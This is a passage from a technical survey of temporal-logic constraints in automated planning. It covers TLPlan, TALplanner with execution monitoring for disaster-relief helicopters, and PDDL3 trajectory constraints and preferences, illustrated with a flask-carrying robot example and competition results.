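All three conditions have the form "if this is true now, that must be true in the next state". Progression turns them into a list of requirements on the successor states, such as "B is clear or has A on it" and "the hand isn't holding D". The next progression checks those requirements and discards them, so the label's length rises and falls with the number of towers but doesn't keep growing. The planner therefore also detects a bad move as soon as it expands the state the move leads to, which is about as early as pruning can work.

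This formula is good by the standard for control knowledge. It excludes none of the shortest plans, and with it TLPlan finds a plan in polynomial time without backtracking. That plan has at most twice as many actions as the shortest one.

### Experiments and the 2002 competition

Bacchus and Kabanza compared TLPlan with several planners of the time, most importantly Blackbox and IPP, the best performers in the 1998 planning competition. TLPlan used depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it can before trying another. It ran on a 200 MHz machine with 128 MB of memory, while Blackbox and IPP ran on a 296 MHz machine with 256 MB.

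| Task | TLPlan | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 100 blocks in about 8 minutes | Limit at 11 to 12 blocks |
| Briefcase world, collecting 6 objects | 0.047 seconds | IPP: 3,094 seconds |
| Briefcase world, collecting 7 objects | 0.070 seconds | IPP: no plan after 11,053 seconds |
| Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes), 30 problems | 0.2 to 14.5 seconds each | Blackbox: 0.6 to 1,609 seconds each |

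In the blocks world, the three versions of the control formula made the planner progressively faster. Each data point is an average over ten random problems. The full formula also helped TLPlan find shortest plans with breadth-first search, which tries all plans of one length before any longer ones. TLPlan solved problems with 18 blocks in 42 seconds on average with the formula, but took more than 1,000 seconds for seven blocks without it.

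TLPlan was fast and still found short plans. In the 30 logistics problems, its plan was shorter than Blackbox's in 29 and the same length in the other, although depth-first search is not designed to find short plans. The control formula for logistics stops trucks from driving to places where they have nothing to pick up or deliver, which was enough to keep the plans short.

Blackbox and IPP had no advice about the domains, so these comparisons show how much the formulas help, but not much about whether TLPlan uses advice better than other planners do. Two comparisons with planners that also used advice are more relevant to that question. PRODIGY, an older planner, had eleven control rules for the blocks world, but solved only four of ten problems with nine blocks and none of the larger ones. Its rules were also harder to write, since many of them referred to the planner's internal choices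 instead of to blocks and towers. Srivastava and Kambhampati had built customised planners from advice much like TLPlan's. By their published figures, these planners took about a minute to solve a problem with 14 blocks, which TLPlan solved in about 0.24 seconds. Different machines may well explain part of this 250-fold gap, but are very unlikely to explain all of it.

TLPlan's drawback is that somebody has to write the formulas. The one for logistics, with its auxiliary definitions, fills more than two printed pages. Bacchus and Kabanza admit that they have no definitive answer on how practical this is. Their best evidence is anecdotal and comes from undergraduates at the University of Waterloo who used TLPlan for course projects. One student wrote a car pool planner whose control formulas pruned over 80% of the states generated during the search. It produced plans of about 50 steps in about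 a minute.

The 2002 international planning competition was a broader test. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011), the organisers' report, separates fully automated planners from "hand-coded" ones, which receive advice about each domain. TLPlan solved all 894 problems it attempted and won the prize for the best hand-coded planner, and the organisers praised its speed and the quality of its plans. SHOP2, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones using recipes supplied by the user, solved 899 of 904. TALplanner, a planner for unmanned aircraft based on TLPlan's idea, solved all 610 it attempted but did not enter the tracks with numerical quantities.

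The margin over the other hand-coded planners was therefore small, and the organisers chose to reward breadth. *SHOP2* (2011) reports that none of the three dominated the others in plan quality, and all three were generally much faster than most of the automated planners. But the automated planners were catching up. One of them, FF, also tried 76 of the problems intended for hand-coded planners and solved 70 without any advice, according to the results page of ICAPS, the conference series on automated planning.

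None of these tests measured safety. Every formula in them was meant to save time, and if one had failed to exclude a plan it should have, the only result would have been a slower search or a clumsier plan.

### What progression misses

When a label becomes FALSE, no continuation of the partial plan can satisfy the original formula, so discarding that plan is sound. However, progression also keeps some partial plans that can no longer satisfy the formula.

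One reason is that progression doesn't check liveness. Suppose an inspector in Y has to see the open flask on its way to L, so that the constraint is `eventually (flask(Y) and not sealed)`. If the robot seals the flask first, it can never satisfy this constraint, because no action unseals a flask. But the rule for `eventually` only tests the current state and otherwise passes the formula on, so the label stays the same however long the robot moves around with the sealed flask.

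A modeller who anticipates this can rephrase the constraint. In the flask world, `(not sealed) until flask(Y)` expresses the same requirement, and it becomes FALSE as soon as the planner expands the state in which the flask is sealed too early. Bacchus and Kabanza allow for such additional prohibitions, and they use a related technique in a version of the blocks world with limited table space. The planner must eventually uncover a certain block, and their formula requires the number of blocks on top of it to fall with every step until it is clear. Any step before then that doesn't reduce the number violates the formula immediately.

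The other reason is that progression does no theorem proving. Nothing can satisfy `eventually (sealed and not sealed)`, but progression only checks the contradiction state by state and cannot establish that it will fail in all of them. It can also detect a contradiction late. The constraints `always not at(C)` and `next next at(C)` are incompatible from the start, yet the label becomes FALSE only when the planner progresses it through the third state. Detecting all such cases would require a complete theorem prover, and deciding whether an LTL formula is valid is PSPACE-complete even without quantifiers.

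None of this matters much for control knowledge, as long as the planner prunes enough to be fast. It is also tolerable for a hard constraint if something checks the finished plan before the planner returns it.

Pruning can also remove too much, since even an exhaustive search finds a plan only if some plan obeys the formula. This needs extra care when one formula contains both advice and safety rules. In the original flask problem, "never enter X" is sound advice, since the shortest plan goes through C and the route through X only wastes time. The room-C rule can also be satisfied on its own, by the detour through X, but the rule and the advice together leave no plan. Bacchus and Kabanza praise their formulas as modular because a new condition never weakens the pruning of the old ones. But old advice may have relied on plans that a new safety rule forbids, so whoever adds the rule has to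 recheck the advice.

### The unchecked last state

The published pseudocode for TLPlan takes a state *w*, its label *f* and the plan so far, and proceeds in this order:

1. If *w* satisfies the goal, return the plan.
2. Progress *f* through *w*.
3. If the result is FALSE, report failure for this branch.
4. Otherwise choose an applicable action, apply it, and repeat the procedure for the new state with the new label.

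The planner tests the goal before it progresses the label. A state's label reflects only the states before it, so the planner returns a plan without evaluating the formula on the last state.

Suppose the goal is for the robot to be in C carrying the flask, `at(C) and held`, and the constraint is the room-C rule. The rule forbids exactly this, so no valid plan exists. In the initial state, the goal is false and progression leaves the rule unchanged. The same is true after the robot picks up the flask. The robot then moves to C, and the resulting state (C, held, open) satisfies the goal. The planner therefore stops at step 1 and returns "pick, move to C" without reaching step 2, where it would have found the violation.

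The gap also matters when the goal and the constraint are compatible, whereas a modeller would probably notice a contradiction between them. If the goal is `held` and the sealing rule is `always (held implies sealed)`, the plan "seal, pick" satisfies both. But a breadth-first search tries "pick" first, finds that the goal is true, and returns a plan that leaves the robot holding an open flask.

This reading is based on the pseudocode, and the program itself may order the steps differently. The University of Toronto's *TLPlan features* page offers the source code of the version that won in 2002. The order in the pseudocode is reasonable for the purpose Bacchus and Kabanza had in mind. If the formula is only advice, it would make little sense to reject a plan that reaches the goal because its last step was unwise. They call the algorithm sound because every plan it returns reaches the goal,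 and they do not claim that the plan satisfies the formula.

To enforce a hard constraint, the planner has to progress the label before testing the goal. This order catches both violations above, but it doesn't catch every violation. Under the constraint `eventually at(X)`, the short plan ends in L with the label still `eventually at(X)`. The label isn't FALSE because the robot could still go to X, so the planner would accept the plan even though it never visits X.

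The planner therefore also has to settle what remains of the label when the plan stops. In Bacchus and Kabanza's semantics the last state repeats forever, which makes this easy. If nothing ever changes again, then `next f`, `always f` and `eventually f` are all true exactly when `f` is true, and `f until g` is true exactly when `g` is. Applying these equivalences from the outside in removes every temporal operator and leaves an ordinary formula to evaluate on the last state. The repaired procedure is:

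1. Progress *f* through *w*. If the result is FALSE, report failure for this branch.
2. If *w* satisfies the goal, and the new label is true when *w* repeats forever, return the plan.
3. Otherwise apply an action and continue, even if *w* satisfies the goal.

With `eventually at(X)`, the planner now rejects the short plan because `at(X)` is false in L, and a breadth-first search then finds the five-action detour. With the contradictory goal, the planner abandons every branch where the robot carries the flask into C. If it doesn't keep revisiting the same states with the same labels, it runs out of branches and reports that no plan exists.

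Bacchus and Kabanza mention that progression can be combined with such a check, which they call idling. They had already worked it out for planning with temporally extended goals, which are hard constraints on the trajectory, such as a deadline or a fact that must stay true throughout. They describe these goals as a generalisation of Weld and Etzioni's safety and maintenance goals. An ordinary goal *g* is the special case `eventually always g`, since on a trajectory that repeats its last state forever this formula is true exactly when the last state satisfies *g*. Bacchus and Kabanza therefore had one method for enforcing constraints and another for giving advice, and the two differ mainly in what happens when the plan ends.

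Even with the repair, the planner only prunes the search and doesn't guide the robot towards X. In a building with five rooms the search soon reaches X anyway, but in a large building it may take far too long, and the modeller then has to write control knowledge for the constraint as well as for the goal. Baier and McIlraith avoided this by translating temporally extended goals into an ordinary planning problem, so that a planner could estimate how far each state was from satisfying them. On standard test domains their approach consistently outperformed TLPlan, often by orders of magnitude.

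## TALplanner: control rules for unmanned aircraft and checks during flight

A research group at Linköping University in Sweden accepted the laborious work of writing control knowledge by hand to make planning faster. The group was developing an autonomous helicopter that would have to plan during its missions. As Doherty and Kvarnström explain in *TALplanner*, the helicopter needed plans in time to act on them. The group kept TLPlan's forward search but replaced linear temporal logic with its own Temporal Action Logic (TAL).

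TALplanner later became part of a system that also checks temporal formulas while an unmanned helicopter flies. These checks matter for safety because a plan can satisfy every constraint in the model and still violate one during flight.

### Rules with explicit times

LTL formulas refer to later states through operators such as `next`, while TAL formulas include the time explicitly. `[t] held` means that the robot is holding the flask at time t, so the room-C rule becomes `for all t: [t] not (at(C) and held)`. Explicit times also allow deadlines, such as requiring a helicopter to set off for its destination within 30 seconds of taking off. A partial plan with only a take-off doesn't break this rule, because TALplanner treats everything after the last planned action as unknown. TALplanner rejects the plan only after adding 30 seconds of other actions.

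In *TALplanner* (2001), a longer paper with the same main title, Kvarnström and Doherty describe actions that last several time steps and change facts along the way. Actions can also overlap and share resources such as fuel. If one action uses a resource while another supplies it, the planner assumes the worst order. Suppose a vehicle has 30 units of fuel, and one action adds 20 while another burns 40. There would be enough fuel if the 20 units were added first, but the planner rejects the combination because the burning might come first.

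Control rules also have a different status in TALplanner than in TLPlan. Kvarnström and Doherty explain that a rule with explicit times is part of the goal in TALplanner, and that the planner checks it on the complete plan. This check covers the last state, where TLPlan's published algorithm leaves a gap. TALplanner also accepts rules written with LTL-style operators but uses them only for pruning, so a modeller who wants a hard constraint should write it with explicit times.

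### From a rule to a pruned branch

TALplanner can evaluate a rule on the sequence of states, without storing a progressed formula for every partial plan. However, a good partial plan may not yet satisfy a rule that the finished plan must satisfy. TALplanner therefore extracts from each rule, before the search, the conditions that every partial plan must already meet.

Kvarnström and Doherty's example is a robot with two grippers that has to carry three balls from room A to room B. One of their rules is that the robot shouldn't pick up a ball unless the goal requires that ball to be in another room. With `carried(ball)` short for "some gripper holds the ball", and `misplaced(ball)` short for "the goal puts the ball in a different room from the one it is in", the rule is:

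`for all t, ball: [t] (not carried(ball) and not misplaced(ball)) implies [t+1] not carried(ball)`

The analysis for the pick action goes as follows:

1. The rule compares the states at t and t+1, so the planner can apply it only when later actions can no longer change either state. In a plan without overlapping actions, this covers all states up to the end of the last action.
2. The planner checked the earlier states when it added the earlier actions, so it only has to check the newest action.
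3. If that action picks up ball b, it takes one time step and changes `carried` for no other ball. The rule can therefore fail only for b.
4. The action's precondition implies that b isn't carried at t, and its effect is that b is carried at t+1. With both filled in, all that remains of the rule is `[t] misplaced(b)`.
5. This condition refers only to the state before the action, so TALplanner adds it to the precondition for picking up a ball.

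Suppose the robot has taken two balls to room B and put the first one down. That ball is now in the right room, so it isn't misplaced. TLPlan would generate the state in which the robot picks it up again and then discard that branch, whereas TALplanner never generates that state.

For a safety rule such as the room-C rule, this analysis can add the preconditions that a modeller would otherwise write by hand. If somebody adds an action, the planner repeats the analysis to cover it.

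TALplanner has an optional check that skips states it has already visited, which can cause problems for rules about the past. The published algorithm compares only the states, not how the plan reached them. Under the hygiene rule, it could discard a plan in which the robot has used the air shower because another plan reached the same state without using it. The modeller should switch the check off for such rules.

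### The comparison with TLPlan

Doherty and Kvarnström compared TLPlan with two early versions of TALplanner, one that progressed formulas and one that evaluated them. All three ran on the same 333 MHz computer with 256 MB of memory. These are some of the results for the blocks world:

| Blocks | TLPlan | TALplanner with progression | TALplanner with evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.11 s, 3 MB | 0.11 s, 7 MB | 0.06 s, 7 MB |
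| 140 | 185 s, 28 MB | 39 s, 9 MB | 42 s, 7 MB |
| 460 | 32,303 s, 179 MB | 3,208 s, 40 MB | 1,900 s, 10 MB |
| 820 | Not enough memory | 10,487 s, 96 MB | 12,838 s, 19 MB |

TALplanner was also faster on all 30 logistics problems, in several cases by a factor of 30 to 75. But this is weak evidence for the merits of TAL, because the planners used equivalent control rules, tried actions in the same order and generated the same number of states. Doherty and Kvarnström attribute the speed-up mainly to more efficient code. Evaluation clearly saved memory on large problems, but wasn't consistently faster than progression. These versions also predate most of the rule analysis described above. According to Kvarnström and Doherty, later improvements, including that analysis, made TALplanner many orders of magnitude faster on large problems.

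### Why a correct plan can fail in the air

*A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) applies TALplanner to disaster relief. After a tsunami, helicopters have to deliver boxes of food and medicine to injured people. A helicopter can lift a single box with an electromagnet on a winch, or load several boxes onto a carrier and lift the carrier. With four boxes, one carrier and one helicopter, a plan has about 150 to 250 actions, and the planner typically finds it in less than a second.

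One of the control rules forbids a helicopter from preparing to lift a carrier if a nearby box isn't properly placed on it, because the carrier may be unbalanced. The planner can ensure that no predicted state breaks this rule. But a box may slip after the helicopter has put it down, leaving the real carrier unbalanced even though the predicted one isn't. The helicopter may also drop its cargo in flight or fail to take off because the carrier is too heavy. Each case violates one of the classical assumptions, either that only the agent changes the world or that actions have their modelled effects.

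Doherty and colleagues want a person to decide which conditions matter and to write those as temporal formulas. They reject the obvious alternative, raising an alarm whenever the observed state differs from the predicted one, because most differences are harmless. If the plan predicts an altitude of 5 metres and the sensor reads 4.984, there is no reason to abort the mission.

### Progressing formulas over sensor data

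The program DyKnow regularly combines sensor data into a state containing the facts that the active formulas refer to. The execution monitor progresses each formula through each new state, using much the same rules as TLPlan, and reports a failure when the result is FALSE. The planner instead evaluates its rules directly, which works well because it can analyse in advance what each action might change. The monitor can't rely on that analysis because it has to detect events that the action descriptions don't predict.

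The formulas include time bounds in milliseconds, counted from the current state. For the action of attaching a box, one monitor is:

`eventually[0,5000] always[0,1000] attached(uav, box)`

Within five seconds, a period must begin in which the box stays attached for at least one second. The second condition is there because the magnet may touch the box briefly without getting a proper hold. Suppose a new state arrives every 100 milliseconds and the magnet makes contact twice:

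| Time since the action began | Sensed state | What the formula still requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.9 s | Not attached | A one-second hold that begins by 5 s |
| 2.0 to 2.2 s | Attached | This hold lasts for a second, or another begins by 5 s |
| 2.3 s | Not attached | Another hold that begins by 5 s |
| 4.0 to 4.9 s | Attached | This hold lasts until 5 s, or another begins by 5 s |
| 5.0 s | Attached | Nothing, because the formula is now TRUE |

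If the second contact came at 5.2 seconds, the monitor would report a failure even if the magnet then held the box firmly.

This formula belongs to a single action. TALplanner fills in the particular helicopter and box, and the system activates the monitor just before the action starts. Other formulas, such as `always altitude(uav) <= 50` for every helicopter, apply to the whole mission.

Some conditions should hold from one action until another. Once attached, a box should stay attached until the helicopter deliberately releases it, perhaps several minutes later. A mission-wide formula can only approximate this, for example by requiring the box to stay attached from the time the helicopter reaches 7 metres until it descends to 4. That formula would not detect a box falling off while the helicopter is still climbing at 6 metres. Doherty and colleagues therefore add facts that record which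 action the helicopter is executing. The monitor for the attach action can then require the box to stay attached until the matching detach action begins.

The system can generate many such monitors from the plan. If one action makes a fact true and a later action needs it, the monitor can check that the fact stays true between them. The modeller marks which preconditions, effects and durations to monitor, because some take a lot of resources to sense or don't matter much.

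A monitor detects violations but doesn't prevent them. Doherty and colleagues make this point about a rule that a moving helicopter must keep its winch raised, and the flight software has to enforce that rule. The limitation is serious for safety properties because their violations can't be undone. By the time the altitude monitor reports a failure, the helicopter is already above 50 metres. If 50 metres is the actual safety limit, the modeller should monitor a lower limit.

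### After an alarm

When a monitor fails, the helicopter cancels its plan, brakes if necessary and hovers. It then carries out any recovery action the modeller has attached to the formula. After a failed take-off, for instance, this action can lower the estimate of how many boxes the helicopter can lift. After repeated failures, it can drop some goals or ask a person for help. TALplanner then makes a new plan from the current state.

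The new plan satisfies the control rules from that state onwards, but the planner may no longer have the history needed to check a rule about the past. If the robot in the flask example had visited C before the alarm, the planner would have no record of the visit when it applied the hygiene rule. The modeller would again need a fact like `exposed` to preserve this information.

Replanning also depends on knowing the current state. In the simulator, DyKnow can look up where a dropped box has rolled. Doherty and colleagues had not yet tested recovery with real objects, and they suggest that a human operator might at first help find dropped ones.

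### What the group tested

In one flight test, two of the helicopters searched an area of 290 by 185 metres for eleven people and dummies. They found all eleven and made three false detections. The test covered the search and image recognition, not the monitors.

The delivery mission ran only in simulation because the winch and electromagnet weren't ready, but it used the same flight control software as the real helicopter. The group simulated faults such as dropped boxes and failed take-offs. Unplanned faults also occurred in the simulator because boxes could bounce and roll away after release. On the real helicopter, the group tested only monitors for flight itself, and it flew so reliably that there were few failures to detect.

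Doherty and colleagues measured the computing time their monitors needed. On the helicopter's 1.4 GHz computer, they tested a formula requiring that a fact never stay false for more than a second. In the worst case, the computer could progress about 2,500 copies of it in the 100 milliseconds between two states. Their missions needed at most a few dozen formulas at once, so the monitors were fast enough to run on board. Doherty and colleagues report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or success rate for recovery, so their results don't show that the monitors caught the failures that mattered.

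### False alarms

Repeated false alarms from a monitor can stop a mission altogether, because the helicopter responds to each one as a real failure. Doherty and colleagues say that avoiding false alarms may sometimes matter more than detecting every failure that isn't catastrophic. Even working sensors are noisy, and data can arrive late, out of order or not at all.

Part of the solution is to construct the states more carefully. DyKnow can fill short gaps from earlier values and combine several sensors to reduce noise. It can also wait briefly for late data before it passes a state on, but this delays the detection of a real failure by the same amount.

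The other part is to write more tolerant formulas. `always speed(uav) <= T` raises an alarm after a single bad reading. `always eventually[0,1000] speed(uav) <= T` raises one only if the sensed speed stays above T for more than a second. But it also accepts a helicopter flying too fast nearly all the time, as long as one reading per second is low enough. A stricter formula requires the speed to return to the permitted range soon after any reading above T and to stay there for a minimum time.

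All of these tolerant formulas permit some real violations. That is reasonable for a speed limit with a built-in margin, since a second of speeding does little harm, but it would be a mistake for a rule against hitting people, where one brief violation can seriously injure someone.

Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center and elsewhere, expect future autonomous aircraft to perceive their surroundings with neural networks, which are hard to verify in advance with current methods. They therefore want monitors to check the networks' inputs and outputs during operation. A perception network might also supply the facts that other monitors rely on. If it overlooks a person on the ground, a rule against lowering a box onto people will appear satisfied in every sensed state.

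## PDDL3: trajectory constraints in the standard planning language

TLPlan and TALplanner each had their own notation, so a modeller had to write the room-C rule separately for each, and most planners couldn't read either version. Planners shared an input language, PDDL, but its goals described only the final state. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) added trajectory constraints to PDDL for the 2006 planning competition. Researchers still use the extended language, PDDL3, most recently to train language models to plan.

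Gerevini and Long mainly wanted a way to say what makes a plan good. Earlier competitions had emphasised speed, and in domains without numerical quantities they judged a plan's quality only by its length. Gerevini and Long also allowed for safety rules. A PDDL task has two files, a domain file that describes the actions and a problem file that gives the initial state and the goal. Constraints can go in either, and a valid plan must satisfy all of them as if they were extra goals. *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0*, by Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues, lists only hard constraints for the domain file and allows preferences over trajectories in the problem file. A laboratory can therefore put the room-C rule in the domain file once, and people who write new delivery tasks don't have to remember it.

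### The operators and what they mean

A plan produces states S₀, …, Sₙ at times 0, t₁, …, tₙ. If actions have no durations, the times count steps, so tᵢ = i when there is one action per step. Below, φ and ψ are formulas about a single state. The definitions of the last two operators follow *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017).

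| Operator | Condition on the trajectory |
|---|---|
| `(at end φ)` | φ is true in Sₙ |
| `(always φ)` | φ is true in Sᵢ for every i from 0 to n |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ is true in Sᵢ for some i from 0 to n |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | For every i with φ true in Sᵢ, there is a j ≥ i such that φ is true from Sᵢ to Sⱼ and false in every later state |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | For every i with φ true in Sᵢ, ψ is true in Sⱼ for some j < i |
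| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | For every i with φ true in Sᵢ, ψ is true in Sⱼ for some j ≥ i |
| `(within t φ)` | φ is true in some Sᵢ with tᵢ ≤ t |
| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | For every i with φ true in Sᵢ, ψ is true in some Sⱼ with j ≥ i and tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ t |
| `(hold-during u v φ)` | If tₙ > u, φ is true in the state that the plan is in at time u and in every state that begins at or after u and before v; otherwise φ is true in Sₙ |
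| `(hold-after t φ)` | If tₙ > t, φ is true in some Sᵢ with tᵢ > t; otherwise φ is true in Sₙ |

A goal condition without an operator counts as `at end`, so old problem files keep their meaning.

The name `at-most-once` is slightly misleading, because φ may stay true for many states as long as it doesn't become true again after becoming false. `(at-most-once (held))` lets the robot carry the flask any distance but not put it down and pick it up again. Gerevini and Long also give a translation into temporal logic, `always (φ implies (φ until always not φ))`, which doesn't quite match their definition. In the short plan the flask reaches L and stays there, so `(at-most-once (flask L))` is true by the definition. The translation is false, because its "until" requires a later state in which the flask has left L. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala avoid this problem in their 2022 work on action constraints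 by using a translation that adds the marker `final` for the last state.

`hold-after` needs more caution because its definitions differ. Gerevini and Long write that φ "must be true after time" t, and they translate this as `(sometime-after d φ)`, where d is a fact that becomes true at time t. Since d is still true in the last state, φ must be true there too. Marzal and colleagues require φ to be true in only one later state. In the sealed detour, the robot is in X after the third action and ends in L, so the plan satisfies `(hold-after 2 (at X))` by their definition but violates both Gerevini and Long's wording and their translation. A modeller who wants φ to be true in every state from time t onwards can use `(always (imply d φ))` with the same d.

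### The flask constraints and two traps

In PDDL3, the two flask rules look like this:

```
(:constraints
  (and (always (not (and (at C) (held))))
       (sometime-before (held) (sealed))))
```

The sealed detour satisfies both constraints. The short plan and the plain detour fail the second because the robot holds the flask in S₁ and the flask was open in S₀. `sometime-before` requires sealing only if the robot lifts the flask, so it avoids the mistake in `(not held) until sealed`, which requires sealing in every plan.

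Modellers can still make mistakes with both operators. `always` includes the initial state S₀, which no plan can change. If a modeller shortens the sealing rule to `(always (sealed))`, the problem has no solution, because the flask starts open and every plan violates the constraint before the robot acts. The planner would give the same answer if a locked door cut off the only safe route, so the modeller may look for the fault in the building instead of in the formula.

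`sometime-before` requires a strictly earlier state, while `sometime-after` also accepts the same state. Suppose the laboratory buys a gripper that seals the flask as it lifts it. `held` and `sealed` then become true together in S₁, and the flask is not sealed in any earlier state, so the `sometime-before` constraint rejects the plan even though the robot never carries an open flask. If the robot starts with a sealed flask in its gripper, no plan is valid, because no state comes before S₀.

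The operator can also be too lenient, because it only requires the condition to have held in some earlier state. If the model had an action for unsealing, the robot could seal the flask, unseal it and then carry it open. `(always (imply (held) (sealed)))` handles all three cases correctly. In the original flask problem it allows the same plans as the operator, so it is the safer way to write the rule.

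### What the ban on nesting leaves out

The operators accept only ordinary formulas, so a modeller can't nest temporal operators. Gerevini and Long (2005) explain in *BNF Description of PDDL3.0* that this keeps the problems more tractable. The teams also had little time to prepare for the competition. Operators with two arguments, such as `sometime-after`, partly make up for this restriction because they stand for common nested formulas.

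Marzal and colleagues point out that PDDL3 can't express persistence, such as a condition that must become true before a deadline and then stay true. That would take an `always` inside a `within`. The helicopter's monitor for attaching a box checks this kind of condition, because the box has to stay attached for a full second. PDDL3 also can't start a deadline when a condition ends, since `always-within` counts from each state in which the condition is true.

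Gerevini and Long also left out `until` and `next`. Their example for `until` is a truck that must stay at the depot until somebody has loaded it, and they suggest an `always-until` operator for a later version. They excluded `next` because actions can run in parallel, so the next state may come from an action unrelated to the condition. They knew that TLPlan and TALplanner relied on `next` for control rules, but they were designing a language for plan quality. Without `next`, PDDL3 has no direct counterpart to TLPlan's blocks-world advice, in which every condition concerns the next state.

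The hygiene rule is a safety rule that PDDL3's untimed operators cannot express. After a visit to C, the robot has to pass through X before it picks up the flask. `(sometime-after (at C) (at X))` requires the robot to visit X later, but it may pick up the flask first, put it down, go to X and then come back for the flask. `(sometime-before (held) (at X))` requires a trip to X even if the robot has never been in C, and a single trip satisfies it for the rest of the plan. Combining operators does not help, because each constraint that rejects the plan with the premature pick also rejects some plan that obeys the rule. The modeller has to bring back the extra fact `exposed`, which the action descriptions must keep up to date, and write `(always (not (and (exposed) (held))))`.

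### Preferences and the plan metric

A modeller turns a constraint into a preference by wrapping it in `preference`, as in `(preference crowd (always (not (and (at C) (held)))))`. The wrapped formula affects a plan's score but not its validity. `(is-violated crowd)` gives the number of violated preferences with that name, and the plan metric combines such counts with other quantities.

Suppose a laboratory writes both flask rules as preferences, `crowd` for the room-C rule and `seal` for the sealing rule, and uses this metric:

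```
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time)
     (* 8 (is-violated crowd))
     (* 3 (is-violated seal))))
```

Every action takes one minute. Later, a faulty door makes the move between X and Y take ten.

| Plan | Violated preferences | Score, X–Y takes 1 minute | Score, X–Y takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short plan | `crowd`, `seal` | 15 | 15 |
| Seal, then go through C | `crowd` | 13 | 13 |
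| Detour | `seal` | 8 | 17 |
| Sealed detour | none | 6 | 15 |

At first, the sealed detour is the best plan by a wide margin. With the faulty door, the best plan takes the flask through the crowd, even though the weights are the same. The safe plan is best only as long as the move takes less than eight minutes, and the person who chose the weights may never have worked out that limit.

One of Gerevini and Long's examples works the same way. A person must finish three jobs and would also like a coffee break, company during the break and time to review a paper. The best plan skips all three preferences, which is sensible for things like coffee breaks. Lower scores are better, and this plan scores 27 while the alternatives score 34 and 40, because each extra hour adds 5 to the score.

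Raising the weight can help, but Gerevini and Long note that it must exceed any value the rest of the metric could reach, and that this limit may be impossible to determine. They offer a metric that adds 1 − 1/`total-time` to the violation count. The time term is always below 1, so a plan that satisfies the constraint, however slow, scores better than any plan that violates it. If the only remaining route goes through C, the planner will reject it only if the constraint is hard.

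The counting rules hold some further surprises for anyone who uses preferences for safety:

- An unnamed preference has a weight of 1. Once it has a name, it costs nothing unless the metric mentions that name.
- With five flasks, a preference around the whole "for all flasks" formula counts at most one violation. After the robot has carried one flask through C, the other four can follow at no further cost. A "for all" outside the preference creates one preference per flask, so the count can reach five.
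- A preference in an action's precondition counts every time the action violates it. If the modeller attaches "the gripper is empty" to the moves into C, five trips with the flask cost five times as much as one, unlike with a preference over the trajectory.

### The 2006 competition

The fifth International Planning Competition tested the new language on seven domains. These had 36 variants and 978 problems in total, according to Gerevini's *5th International Planning Competition*. During the tests, Gerevini, Bonet and Givan (2006) wrote in *Fifth International Planning Competition* that more than half of the planners supported at least some of the new features. Gerevini's final count was five out of twelve planners.

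Two of the six problem categories used no PDDL3 features. In the other four, the organisers ranked planners in each domain by the number of problems they solved and the quality of their plans, with 30 minutes of computing time per problem.

| Category | New features | First places | Second places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple preferences | Preferences over goals | SGPlan5: 6 | MIPS-XXL: 4, YochanPS: 4, MIPS-BDD: 1 |
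| Qualitative preferences | Preferences over trajectories, without time limits | SGPlan5: 5 | HPlan-P: 5 |
| Constraints | Hard trajectory constraints, with time and numbers | SGPlan5: 3 | MIPS-XXL: 3 |
| Complex preferences | Preferences over goals and trajectories, with time and numbers | SGPlan5: 5 | MIPS-XXL: 3 |

SGPlan5, which splits a problem into parts and solves them by heuristic search, took every first place and won the prize for planners that don't guarantee optimal plans. The organisers warn on the IPC-5 results page against concluding that one planner is better than another in general. The ranking also compares planners only with each other, and no optimal planner solved most of the problems, so the results don't show how close the winning plans came to optimal.

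HPlan-P extended TLPlan by adding search guidance that TLPlan lacked. Baier, Hussell and colleagues (ICAPS *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning*, 2006) describe how it turns each preference into an automaton. The planner can use the automaton's state to gauge how far it still is from satisfying the preference. Once it has found a plan, it keeps looking for better ones and discards partial plans whose estimated best score is worse than that of the best plan so far. It prunes every partial plan that has already broken a hard constraint.

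Only one category covered hard constraints, and the published examples concern efficiency. In one shopping problem, trucks buy goods at markets and take them to a depot. Sending two trucks to the same market at once carries a penalty of 2, leaving a truck unused carries a penalty of 3, and shortfalls in the stored goods carry penalties of between 8 and 12. Two constraints on the order in which goods reach the depot carry the highest penalty, 13. Gerevini and Long explain that, apart from those two, the way a plan achieves the goals matters less here than achieving them. With a safety rule, the way the plan achieves the goals would matter more than achieving them.

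### Constraints on actions

Gerevini and Long saw a use for constraints on actions but restricted PDDL3's constraints to states. Some rules can only be expressed by referring to actions. Suppose the robot can seal the flask with a clamp or with a glue that gives off fumes, and the model describes both actions only as making `sealed` true. The two plans pass through identical states, so no constraint on states can forbid the glue without also forbidding the clamp.

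In *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala apply the untimed PDDL3 operators to the sequence of actions. `(always (not glue))` then forbids the glue. `at-most-once` becomes stricter than it is for states, because two consecutive uses of the same action count as two. They also add two operators:

- `(always-next φ ψ)` requires an action of type ψ immediately after each action of type φ. With `(always-next glue ventilate)`, the robot has to ventilate the room straight after gluing, and no plan can end with the gluing.
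- `(pattern φ₁ … φₖ)` requires actions of these types in this order, with any other actions in between.

Action constraints don't replace state constraints. The move from S to C is the same action whether or not the robot is carrying the flask, so banning it would also prevent harmless visits. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala leave constraints that combine states and actions to future work.

One experiment tested action constraints as control knowledge on 160 problems from the 2006 domains. The planner LAMA ran on the original problems and on three versions with advice, written as action constraints, PDDL3 state constraints or LTLf formulas. A program first translated each version with advice into an ordinary planning problem (TCORE did this for PDDL3). LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem.

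| Domain (problems) | No advice | Action constraints | PDDL3 | LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks (30) | 15 | 22 | 18 | 11 |
| Storage (30) | 20 | 30 | 28 | 13 |
| Rover (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Shopping (30) | 30 | 30 | – | 17 |
| Openstack (30) | 30 | 30 | – | 5 |

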